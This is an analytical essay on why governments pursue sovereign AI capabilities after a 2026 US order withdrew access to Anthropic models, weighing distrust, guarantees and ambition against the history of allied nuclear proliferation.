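European politicians took up the argument quickly in June. Semafor reported that the American restrictions had united European leaders in calling for frontier models of their own. It quoted a prominent French far-right leader, who warned that countries without them "will always depend… on the choices of other powers". When asked whether Washington might use AI access to put pressure on Europe, Lescure gave a one-word answer, "unpredictability". France's nuclear force and the Galileo satellite navigation system are precedents for this reasoning.

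The unity did not last. By September, the EU's top leaders favoured building applications on foreign models over trying to develop frontier models, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. Germany then announced plans to become a "sovereign nation" in AI and help found at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, has made this case most persistently. In May 2026, before the American order, he told the French National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state". Xataka's *Solo dos años* (2026) reports that he expected American companies to monopolise the supply of computing power, and compares his warning with Europe's late recognition that it depended on Russian gas. His deadline follows the logic of Fearon's model, in which a state that expects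 to decline has reason to act while it is still relatively strong.

ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises a later column for Le Monde in which Mensch answered Europeans who would rather build on other people's models, as an earlier generation built on the internet. He replied that nobody owned the open protocols the internet ran on, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire a version or cut access without notice. Access came back after June, he wrote, but "Nobody asked our opinion." In November he called it a "complete trap" to build industrial AI without owning the reasoning models underneath.

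Mensch sells the alternative he recommends, so his deadlines deserve some skepticism. DCNews reports that the German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, and that its chief executive said the switch had halved costs and improved overall performance. It also reports that Mensch, when asked in an interview whether firms should accept worse terms for the sake of sovereignty, denied that there was any trade-off. Ecosia's experience suggests that there is one.

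Leicht, who does not sell AI models, gives the most rigorous version of the argument. His first premise is that no economic incentive truly binds the current US administration, so "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". His second is that the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. If both are true, he argues, a reasonable country needs its own frontier model at almost any price, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". He doubts the premises more than the logic, and thinks the best first option is to build leverage and negotiate access.

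Leicht also points out that dependence can be dangerous even if the supplier has no wish to exploit it. The three theories don't cover this danger, because in each of them the supplier breaks a promise to gain something from the other side. Leicht argues that Washington acted in June for domestic cybersecurity reasons and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, without seriously considering the effect on allies.

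### Open weights as insurance

Most states and nearly all firms cannot train a frontier model, so advocates of open weights propose a cheaper kind of self-reliance. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, argued in January 2026 that a country can secure its own access to AI by joining the open-source community, without building everything itself. He wrote that the aim is to "make sure no one else can control what you do with it". He compared open models to Linux and Python, free software that countries use but no country controls.

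Mozilla.ai, a company that promotes open-source AI, made the same case from the customer's side on its blog when only eleven companies could use a new Anthropic model. It warned that anyone whose whole system relies on one model from one laboratory is "one policy decision away from a serious problem". Its chief executive, John Dickerson, thinks the sovereignty problem goes deeper than this worry. The Linux Foundation exists to promote open source, and in a survey for its paper *The Essential Role of Open Source in Sovereign AI*, 89% of respondents called open source essential or very important to sovereign AI.

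A copy stored on the owner's machines protects against several of the dangers above. Nobody can revoke it, raise its price or retire it, and the prompts never reach a foreign server. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* compares the extra cost to an insurance premium and cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI offerings can cost 10% to 30% more. A firm with a €10 million AI bill would then pay an extra €1 million to €3 million a year. At a 10% yearly risk of a cut-off, that would be worth paying if a cut-off cost the firm more than €10 million to €30 million, ignoring any loss from using a weaker model. Many firms that could switch suppliers within a week would lose less than that, but a hospital group or a stock exchange might well lose more.

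The policy doesn't cover the next model, which is where the comparison with Linux is weakest. If Linux's main contributors left, others could continue developing it from the source code, but few users of an open-weight model could train its successor.

### When the dependence moves elsewhere

Critics reply that independence at one layer only moves the dependence to another. "Sovereign" data centres, for example, often rely on American cloud companies to run them. Brookings calls sovereignty over the full range of AI technology "structurally infeasible" for almost any country, and warns that pursuing it can produce protectionism and stranded public investment. Shrivastava (2026), in *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy*, argues that a country that tries to own every layer may spend hundreds of billions of dollars and end up with something worse, years late.

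The chips are the hardest part to replace. Ng, though optimistic about open models, concedes that there are no good substitutes for chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. The Daily Star also names ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print them. Open weights create a different dependence, because many of the most attractive models are Chinese. A European company that leaves Anthropic for DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen no longer needs Washington's permission to run its model, but it needs a Chinese company to keep publishing models. Mensch warns that both the United States and China could impose export controls on AI.

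This objection defeats the claim that only complete independence is safe, since hardly anyone can achieve it. It weakens the case for partial independence much less, because a fallback can improve a state's bargaining position even if the state never uses it. In the printing example, the next-best offer of $3,500 let the publisher take up to $2,000. An offer of $5,000 would have cut that to $500, even if the press never moved. Farrell and Newman similarly treat a state's exposure to chokepoints as depending on how self-sufficient it has become.

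A state that would lose €2 billion if a supplier cut off its AI access might concede nearly that much in a trade dispute to keep it. If an open-weight model on domestic machines would halve the damage, the most the state should concede falls to €1 billion. Dependence on imported chips weakens this position only gradually, since a supplier that refused replacements would need several years to regain its leverage. The British government seems to have similar reasoning in mind, having warned that the country must secure "greater control and leverage over frontier AI". TechRadar's *Keeping your options open* quotes those words in an argument for choice over self-sufficiency.

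Advocates of leverage disagree about how to get it. Leicht wants countries to draw American developers into mutual dependence. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that tying Europe's industry to American frontier laboratories would lead to further capture. Under the hold-up theory, either could be right, depending on who would find it harder to leave. If a European manufacturer rebuilt its factories around one American model while the developer could sell that model anywhere, the manufacturer would be exposed. The two would be more evenly matched if the developer had also spent heavily on something that only European customers could use.

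Bargaining power is useful mainly against a supplier that is bargaining. If Washington was not thinking about its allies at all in June, bargaining power would have done little for them, but a working fallback would still have kept some of their systems running.

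## The case that trust matters less than economic and national ambition

A third view holds that most governments would build AI even if they trusted every developer, because they want industry, jobs, prestige, military strength and models that work well in their own languages. The cases for guarantees and self-reliance both assume instead that governments build it because of what a supplier might do to them. On the third view, distrust serves mainly as a justification. A finance minister who would not subsidise a national AI company just for prestige may agree to once a foreign government has switched off a model.

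The rule *p* × *L* > *C* + *W* leaves these benefits out. With *B* for the yearly value of having a domestic AI industry, it becomes:

*p* × *L* + *B* > *C* + *W*

For the invented state that would lose €2 billion in a cut-off, independence costs €130 million a year, including the cost of using a weaker model. If a domestic industry is worth more than that each year, the state builds even when it sees no risk of a cut-off. If the industry is worth €60 million, building beats signing a second supplier once the yearly risk passes 6%, compared with 12% when the industry's value is left out. Ambition can therefore be much of a state's reason for building even when it would not have built without distrust, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what caused a programme.

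### What governments want

CSET sorts the motives for sovereign AI into national interest (security and prosperity), technological sovereignty (control over data and infrastructure, and less reliance on foreign technology) and soft power (influence through standards and culture). In its five case studies, it attributes national interest to the United States and China, technological sovereignty to France, soft power to Singapore, and all three to India. Only technological sovereignty is closely tied to distrust of suppliers, so distrust is a main motive in two of the five countries.

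The United States provides the strongest support for the ambition view. It hosts most of the leading developers and has little reason to fear a foreign one, yet its 2025 AI Action Plan calls for more data centres, chip factories and energy, in the hope of economic and military gains. Other cases are less clear-cut. In November 2025, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a European preference in public procurement and complained that China and the United States favour their own companies. A protectionist could make the same argument about other industries, so it is not clear evidence of distrust in AI developers. China has plenty of reason for distrust, because the United States restricts its supply of advanced chips.

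*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), by the London think tank Chatham House, reviewed the strategies of 16 middle powers, the EU and the two AI superpowers. It found six reasons for investing in AI: national security, growth, better public services, leverage in the US–China rivalry, national values and language, and dominance of the frontier, which only the United States and China seek. Vietnam and Japan have aims that do not depend on a supplier breaking a promise. Vietnam's 2021 strategy aims for a place among the top four countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, by 2030, and Japan wants AI partly because its working population is shrinking.

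But the security motive involves a good deal of distrust. Chatham House reports that mistrust of American law, especially the CLOUD Act of 2018, influences what middle powers buy. The act lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad.

A bigger problem for the ambition view is that many of these aims don't require independence. Iceland, for example, traded domestic data for access in a partnership with OpenAI meant to help preserve its language. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues that economic and public value comes from applications rather than models. It agrees that full self-sufficiency is out of reach for most countries. It supports keeping some computing power at home for uses such as health care and national security, but considers going without the best systems one of the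 greatest threats to sovereignty.

Chatham House likewise describes deliberate alignment with a superpower as a reasonable choice. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and heavy investment in data centres. Alignment saves the cost of building independent capabilities, but it depends on the superpower staying willing and able to provide access. An ambitious government that trusts its supplier could well accept that risk.

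Supporters of national models reply that a country can't judge how well an industry will do before building it. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* cites POSCO, the South Korean steelmaker, which the World Bank called the world's most efficient steel producer in 1981. The analogy is optimistic because AI developers release much better models every few months, and POSCO's competitors were not improving their steel that quickly.

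There is also a lot of money at stake. Mensch, the head of Mistral, estimates that within five to ten years the EU could spend about €1 trillion a year on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, according to UDN's *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制*. If nothing changes, most of that money would go to American cloud companies. A country that wants a share needs its own companies, even if the American ones are reliable.

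States that want prestige from AI also have to build their own. South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and it cannot become one by subscribing to foreign services. But the lead strategist behind its $75 billion programme, announced in June 2025, also spoke of freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the US–China race.

### Programmes that began before access was withdrawn

National AI programmes began before ChatGPT existed, so fear of losing access to a frontier model like it could not have motivated the first ones. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, date the first wave of strategies to 2017, when Canada and China published plans that stressed scientific leadership and industrial competitiveness. Germany followed in 2018, calling for AI "Made in Germany".

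The push for sovereignty also began before the June 2026 order. The *AI Index Report* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes sovereignty as a central organising principle of government action on AI in 2025. CNAS counted 51 new projects in the second half of that year, more than in any other half-year it has tracked.

The June order can't have caused any of this, but distrust of American supply predates it. According to *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025), the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" shortly before leaving office that gave 18 countries almost unrestricted access to American chips, capped sales to most of the world, and effectively barred 25 adversaries. Frazier argues that this made the United States an unreliable part of other countries' AI supply. The record half-year for new projects came later in 2025, so distrust may have contributed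 to it.

The self-reliance view also predicts early building. CNAS reports that more countries are training models from scratch because they worry about being cut off, and that the number of such models has roughly doubled every year.

The government AI strategies of 2017 and 2018 are therefore the clearest evidence for ambition as a motive. They show that governments will fund AI even when nothing has alarmed them, although a plan to support research and industry is a much smaller commitment than a decision to train a national model.

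### Independence bought from American companies

Governments still buy from American companies when they build their own AI, and would presumably buy less if they feared American control. More than three-fifths of the projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American one. Abu Dhabi's "Sovereign AI Cloud", which has a budget of $3.54 billion, runs on Oracle's cloud and more than 4,000 NVIDIA chips. The Bennett School's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) found that British AI companies lack large early customers and that public spending entrenches the dependence that a sovereignty strategy should reduce.

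In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford HAI brief, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined what NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under the name of sovereignty and concluded that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. NVIDIA has led or supported "AI factories", ready-made computing centres often run by local telecoms companies, in 25 countries. A customer that later switches to another chipmaker may have to rewrite much of its code. OpenAI had 18 country partnerships by June 2026. These can bring local access and customised tools, but partners cannot inspect or modify the underlying models. Stanford HAI has received money from four of the five companies, though the brief's conclusion runs against their commercial interests.

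The sellers also helped create the demand. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Sovereign AI sales reportedly now bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of the company's revenue. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that promises of technological leadership can hide how little say a country keeps over the use of its land and resources. Some governments may therefore be buying sovereign AI because vendors persuaded them that they needed it.

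These purchases are weaker evidence against distrust than they look. Since hardly any national computing project can avoid American technology, even a very suspicious government would probably buy NVIDIA chips and install them at home. It is more useful to look at what governments buy when they have a choice, as they do with cloud services. Meinhardt and colleagues describe three levels of protection:

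| Type of "sovereign" cloud | Who runs it | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Standard service with extra controls | The American company | Data leaving the country |
| Partner-operated service | A local company using American technology | Foreign legal demands for data |
| Disconnected service | Cleared local staff on separate machines | A cut-off |

A government that wants growth or has to satisfy data-protection rules has little reason to go beyond the first two services. A government that fears being cut off should want the disconnected service, which customers use mostly for defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Doubt about continued supply seems to drive decisions about these sensitive uses, while price or other motives drive the rest.

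The amounts of money involved also support this case. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, and doubts that scattered national projects worth a few billion dollars can change much. A few billion dollars can pay for a decent language model and a research centre, but would do little to protect a country against losing access to frontier models.

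However, buying habits may be changing. About half of the projects that CNAS added from January 2026 had no disclosed foreign partner, so the shift probably began before the June order.

### What the June order was for

Those who hold the ambition view also have to account for June, when a supplier's government did withdraw access. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that this was a security dispute in which Washington used the wrong legal instrument, and that Europeans misread it as a "kill switch" aimed at them.

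According to press accounts that Christakis cites, the order was prompted by a report from Amazon, and perhaps others, that the safeguards on the model Fable 5 had been bypassed. Anthropic replied that the bypass method worked only in one narrow context, that it could fix the flaw, and that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce similar output. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone, including Americans.

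On Christakis's reading, the government then had no quick legal way to make a company withdraw an AI model. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. Export controls were available immediately, but they apply to foreigners, so the order named foreigners. Anthropic had no practical way to separate them from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans lost access too, which suggests that the order was not meant to single out Europe.

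Christakis's argument about the target is persuasive, though it relies on press accounts of a decision whose evidence the government kept secret. Christakis also concedes that the dependence is real. One government withdrew a capability worldwide after a reported ninety-minute ultimatum, without consulting its allies. If Christakis is right, a dependent state should lower its estimate of the risk that Washington will use access to coerce it, but not of the risk of another safety shutdown.

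The European reaction gives the ambition view some support. The "kill switch" charge came within hours, before much was known about the order, and Jordan Bardella, a French far-right leader, used the occasion to urge support for Mistral. People react this way when an event suits a policy they already favour. But people who had feared a cut-off for years would have reacted just as quickly.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

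Statements can't show whether ambition or distrust drives spending, because a government that wants an industry and one that fears being cut off can give the same speech. A better test is whether, after a shock to trust, spending changes more than the earlier trend would predict and more than it changes among actors the shock did not affect.

| View | After a supplier breaks a promise | After it offers a credible guarantee |
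|---|---|---|
| Guarantees prevent building | Exposed states raise spending above the trend | They slow down or stop |
| Only one's own capability is safe | Spending rises, though many states had already started | They carry on |
| Ambition drives building | Exposed and unexposed states both follow the earlier trend | They carry on |

Economists call the comparison a difference-in-differences. Suppose exposed states raise their half-yearly spending on independent models from €400 million to €600 million after a shock, while similar unexposed states raise theirs from €400 million to €550 million. General enthusiasm for AI would account for €150 million of the exposed states' increase, and the shock for only €50 million.

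*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications before and after American technology restrictions on China, in affected and unaffected fields. Of the applications filed in China, only those from the United States fell significantly, by 12% to 40% relative to unaffected fields.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the science behind Chinese patents from 2000 to 2025 and finds a sharp, broad rise in the share that comes from China itself. Anyone who looked only at the years around the American restrictions could mistake part of this longer trend for an effect of the restrictions.

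The June order is harder to study because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could instead compare governments that relied heavily on the models with governments that barely used them. This would probably understate the effect of distrust, because even governments that had never used the models learned from the news that they could lose access to others. Researchers could also compare programmes within each country, since fear of a cut-off should raise spending on stored weights and backup computing more than on language datasets or AI lessons in schools.

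CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) offers a baseline, but it covers projects meant to reduce foreign dependency, so it may miss programmes with purely economic aims. Its spending totals also mix announcements with money already spent. Its data end on 30 June 2026, less than three weeks after the order. Governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the second half of 2025, so a rise of ten in the second half of 2026 would only return the number to its level before the order.

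## Promises of protection: what nuclear weapons show

Researchers will need several more years of spending data to tell how the June order changed AI programmes. The history of nuclear weapons provides a much longer record of a similar choice. Since 1945, states that could have built a bomb have had to decide whether to rely on a protector that already had one.

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Sixteen of them launched one, and ten of those acquired weapons they could deliver. A guarantee of protection might work at any of these stages, but keeping a state from exploring a programme is different from making it give up one already under way.

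### What the statistics show

Policymakers in Washington have long believed that security guarantees keep allies from building nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this belief with a statistical analysis of many countries and a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees make recipients less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect was statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, but a significant effect can still be modest, so the finding does not establish that a guarantee would stop a determined state.

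In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Reiter tested different kinds of protection separately. He found clear evidence that hosting foreign nuclear weapons reduced a state's motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances did, and none that foreign troops did. Treaties seem to reassure allies much less than nuclear weapons stationed on their territory.

The design of the alliance may matter too. Narang found that clients of a nuclear-armed state spend less on defence and are less likely to pursue a weapon when their alliance has more precise terms and stronger institutions. If so, a study that treats vague and precise treaties alike will understate the effect of the precise ones. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees have judged the bomb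 essential to their security. On that account, protection would do little to restrain a strong ally, though it can restrain a weak one.

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Sukin points out in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* that a widely used list of defence pacts leaves out the 1953 treaty between the United States and South Korea, one of the best-known nuclear umbrellas, because the Korean War never formally ended. Some studies based on the list also count American pacts with Latin American states from 1945 as nuclear guarantees, though these pacts would not have involved any.

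### Protectors choose whom to protect

Protectors give guarantees mostly to states with dangerous neighbours, and those states also have the most reason to want nuclear weapons. A simple comparison of protected and unprotected states can therefore hide a real effect of guarantees.

Suppose a guarantee of protection halves the chance that a state seeks nuclear weapons. In this example, which uses invented figures, 40 of 100 states face a serious threat. The protector covers 30 of those 40, but only 20 of the other 60.

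| | Protected states that seek the bomb | Unprotected states that seek the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 9 of 30 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Safe | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the guarantee did nothing.

*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) notes that more than half of the thirty or so states that considered nuclear weapons after 1945 were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered them, compared with one of seven Warsaw Pact members. This difference is weak evidence against security guarantees, because American protection is unlikely to have caused it. Several NATO countries were richer and more advanced in physics and engineering, and Moscow had more coercive ways of controlling its allies.

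Researchers can compare states that face similar dangers, but fear is hard to measure. Nuclear programmes may also influence the guarantees that states receive. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that proliferation can itself strengthen a great power's commitment. If a protector makes its best offers to allies that have already started a programme, strong guarantees and nuclear ambitions will appear together in the data.

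These problems affect Reiter's result on stationed weapons less. *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) examined deployments between 1945 and 2000 and found that nuclear powers placed weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and project military power, with preventing proliferation playing little role. Most hosts were therefore threatened states, which should have been more likely than others to want a bomb. If they still wanted one less, the weapons stationed there probably contributed.

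### What European experts say they would want

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by asking the same people about several hypothetical situations. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts from 16 European NATO countries rated their support for a national nuclear weapon on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

Their average rating began at 1.9. It rose to 2.35 if the American president signalled unconditional abandonment, either by refusing to defend their country or by withdrawing all American troops. It was 2.18 if the president threatened not to defend the country unless it spent more on defence, and 2.06 if the country doubled its defence budget without American pressure. Abandonment therefore raised the rating more than pressure did, and pressure raised it more than self-reliance in conventional arms. Even when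 the president signalled abandonment, the average stayed below the neutral point of 3.

Nearly half of the respondents also said that the American alliance was the main reason their government was not pursuing the bomb. Yet the loss of that alliance changed fewer minds than one might expect, probably because other restraints would remain. Respondents also often cited international norms and national identity. European allies may have several reasons not to build the bomb, each sufficient on its own, including the American guarantee.

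The sample is small and should not be treated as representative of European elites. Respondents answered during Russia's war in Ukraine, which probably made abandonment by the United States more frightening, and some may have exaggerated their interest in nuclear weapons to discourage it from leaving. South Korean elites seem more willing to build them. In a survey published in 2024, 53% opposed nuclear weapons, but a majority said they would support them if an "America First" policy hostile to allies returned to the White House.

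### Britain and France

Britain expected its partnership in the Manhattan Project to continue after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which restricted other countries' access to American nuclear information. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb.

Britain decided to build a bomb before the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 gave it a formal American guarantee, so its decision is poor evidence on whether guarantees prevent building. The case is more useful as evidence of what happens when a state loses access to a technology that its own scientists helped create. British scientists already knew much of what they needed, and Britain tested a bomb six years after the McMahon Act cut off its access.

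The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could also build a hydrogen bomb. This left Britain dependent in a way that its governments found easier to accept. Lanoszka observes that Britain, unlike France, cannot maintain its weapons without American technological support.

France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 even though it was a founding member of NATO and had American troops on its soil, which shows that a guarantee does not always prevent a state from building its own weapons. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk a nuclear attack on New York to defend Paris. They also wanted to restore France's standing, since it had lost a war in Indochina and was losing its empire.

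During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States forced Britain and France to abandon their joint invasion of Egypt, which gave both countries the same reason to distrust Washington. Britain, which could hope to regain American help with its nuclear weapons, then worked to repair the relationship. France had much less prospect of getting any help and put more effort into a nuclear force of its own. A loss of trust may therefore push a country further toward independence when it has less to gain from reconciling.

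### West Germany and South Korea

West Germany had Soviet forces across its border. In 1954 it committed not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but it remained interested in them. In 1956, press reports that Washington was considering deep troop cuts alarmed the government in Bonn, which went on to discuss joint nuclear work with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement after he returned to power in France in 1958.

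The United States kept large forces in West Germany, stationed nuclear weapons there that German aircraft could deliver in wartime, and later gave the country a larger part in NATO's nuclear planning. It also pressed West Germany to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which West Germany signed in 1969. Still, Lanoszka notes that West Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons but can enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, which would shorten the path to a bomb. The plants that do this work serve as a hedge, whatever their original purpose.

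Lind and Press (2025) recount that President Richard Nixon withdrew troops from South Korea and told allies to take the main responsibility for their own defence. President Park Chung-hee responded to this weakened guarantee by starting a nuclear weapons programme. Under heavy American pressure, his government agreed to end it in exchange for security assurances, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975.

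President Jimmy Carter had campaigned on withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea, and in mid-1977 the American ambassador met South Korean officials and scientists to discuss how to prevent nuclear weapons work. One scientist suggested that Washington offer South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador thought this was nonsense, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Lanoszka tells the story to show that an ally can have both and still not feel protected. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korea continued to violate nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s.

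This is hard to reconcile with Reiter's finding that stationed nuclear weapons reassure allies and troops do not. South Korea hosted American warheads but still became interested in a bomb when troops left. Lanoszka argues that allies watch conventional forces most closely, because those forces would have to fight from the first day and their departure is easy to see. Both could be right if the number of troops matters less than a sudden change in it, so that a long-standing garrison does little to reassure an ally but its withdrawal causes alarm.

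*In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a dissertation based on declassified American records, found that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all moved some way towards nuclear weapons during the Cold War, even though each had an American guarantee of protection. None of them acquired a weapon, and the guarantees may have helped to prevent it.

### Reassurance and coercion

A protector can discourage an ally from building nuclear weapons by making it feel safe without them or by threatening to punish it for pursuing them. The same guarantee can serve both purposes, because an ally that values protection can be threatened with losing it. War on the Rocks warned that Poland, South Korea and others could face an explicit end to American protection or assurances if they chose to build nuclear weapons.

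Scholars disagree about which American threats did more to keep allies from seeking nuclear weapons. In Lanoszka's account, Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deterred them, especially after Washington had suppressed nuclear work in South Korea and Taiwan, while Gene Gerzhoy argues that threats of abandonment restrained them. Lanoszka is sceptical of both arguments. Washington pressured South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so it is unclear how much other governments learned from it, and both countries later returned to suspicious activities. Threatening to abandon an ally also seems an odd way to restrain it if fear of abandonment makes it want a bomb.

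Lanoszka's main conclusion is that deterring an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than eliminating it later. Once an ally has started a programme, the protector has to repair a guarantee that the ally already considers broken, and the cause of the damage may remain. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological pressure works best at that stage, provided the ally depends on the protector in those areas. Lanoszka considers South Korea an easy target because of the state of its programme, at a time when Washington wanted to show its commitment to non-proliferation.

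When a state decides not to build its own AI, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether it was reassured or coerced. Suppose the invented state with two AI suppliers again faces a 15% yearly risk of a cut-off. Staying with them would cost €160 million a year and independence €130 million, so it builds its own AI. A good enough guarantee would change its mind. So would a threat to withhold another benefit worth €50 million a year, because independence would then cost €180 million. An outsider would see the same restraint in both cases, but the threat would not make the state trust its suppliers any more than before.

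A threat can also backfire by persuading the state that the supplier's government is willing to exploit dependence. If the state then raised its estimate of the risk to 20%, staying would cost €210 million and it would build after all. This example illustrates Lanoszka's objection, which applies mostly to threats involving what the ally already fears losing. Threatening to withhold a loan should damage trust less than threatening to withdraw an army.

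South Korea received reassurance and coercion in the same deal, so their effects cannot be separated precisely. The sequence of events suggests that pressure stopped much of the work on a bomb, while doubt about American protection sustained interest in one. American troop cuts came before the programme, and the prospect of more cuts revived concern about proliferation even after Seoul had ratified the NPT. Pressure alone might have delayed a South Korean bomb without removing the reason for wanting one.

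### When a strong guarantee frightens the ally

Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, thought that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that it took a 95% chance to reassure the Europeans. A more convincing promise may not always reassure an ally, though, because the ally may also worry that its protector is too willing to fight, since much of the fighting would take place on or near the ally's territory.

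In the 1950s, British ministers worried that American actions might lead to a major war. Sukin recounts that in 1954 Britain refused to join an American intervention in Indochina, largely for fear that China would respond and a global war would follow. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, feared that the Americans might lose patience and attack Russia before Russia overtook them. Ministers therefore wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to gain influence in Washington and restrain the United States. Britain had little doubt about American resolve, but distrust of American judgement encouraged it to build the bomb.

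Sukin looked for the same reaction among the British public in a survey experiment in April and May 2021. Sukin asked 1,233 people to imagine that Russia had attacked a NATO country. Most then read that British military officials thought an American response was either very likely or very unlikely, and that it would involve either nuclear or conventional weapons. Participants then said whether they approved of further investment in Britain's own nuclear weapons.

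Approval was 36% among people who read that an American nuclear response was likely, 33% among those who read that it was unlikely, and 30% among those who expected a conventional response. With roughly 250 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of three points and might well produce one of six. Sukin calls the results evidence of a potential backfire effect, and they don't support a much stronger claim. They are stronger evidence against the idea that reassurance substitutes for an ally's own weapons, because a credible nuclear guarantee did not clearly reduce support for those weapons.

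The experiment is also limited as evidence here because Britain already has nuclear weapons. Respondents were choosing whether to invest more in them, which is a much smaller step than building a first one. The 1950s provide better evidence of the mechanism because the people who feared American rashness were also deciding what to build, though they had other motives too.

Similarly, a government might trust an American developer to keep serving it but still fear that the developer or the US government was taking reckless risks with powerful models. Building its own model might get the leading countries to listen to it when they discuss safety, though it would not protect it from an accident abroad.

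### The allied debate in 2026

For decades, American officials worried mainly about the bomb spreading to hostile states such as North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Dalton (2026) writes that many of the states now most likely to seek nuclear weapons are under the American nuclear umbrella. Dalton finds at least some public debate about nuclear options in friendly countries including Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea.

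Chevreuil's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026) reports that debates about acquiring nuclear weapons have intensified significantly in Asia and Europe. South Korean conservatives had campaigned for a bomb for more than a decade before President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke in 2023 of the country's capacity to build one. The main motive was North Korea's arsenal, and doubt about American protection added to the worry. The Washington Declaration, a 2023 agreement that gave Seoul a larger role in planning for nuclear crises, calmed the debate but did not end it. Kim and Huffmon (2025) put South Korean public support for an independent weapon at well over 60%, despite the American commitment.

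Washington has several ways to respond. A Belfer Center (2025) task force on nuclear proliferation recommended a new compact with allies, with stronger assurances and closer integration of allied conventional forces and missile defences. Betts (2025), in *Nervous Allies and Trump*, expected the old question of sharing control of nuclear weapons to return, as nervous allies looked for an option between relying on American promises and building their own bomb. However, Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, notes that China, Russia and countries in the Global South argue that American nuclear guarantees undermine the non-proliferation regime Washington says they support.

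A country can debate nuclear weapons publicly without being close to starting a weapons programme. Donald Trump suggested during his 2016 campaign that he might tolerate Japanese and South Korean bombs, but more than two years into his first term the EastWest Institute's *False Alarm?* found little proliferation activity among allies. One explanation it considered was that American troops were still in place. This fits Lanoszka's view that allies pay more attention to deployments than to speeches. It also suggests that analysts should watch for large troop withdrawals before they predict a wave of new nuclear states. Dalton also calls the inevitability of an allied bomb "illusory" and wants Washington to state its policy clearly.

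The debate shows that a guarantor must continually reassure its allies. The United States has extended nuclear protection to allies for more than seventy years, yet a few years of doubt reopened a question that many of them had apparently settled.

### How much of this applies to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early control of new technologies, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which past mistakes to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

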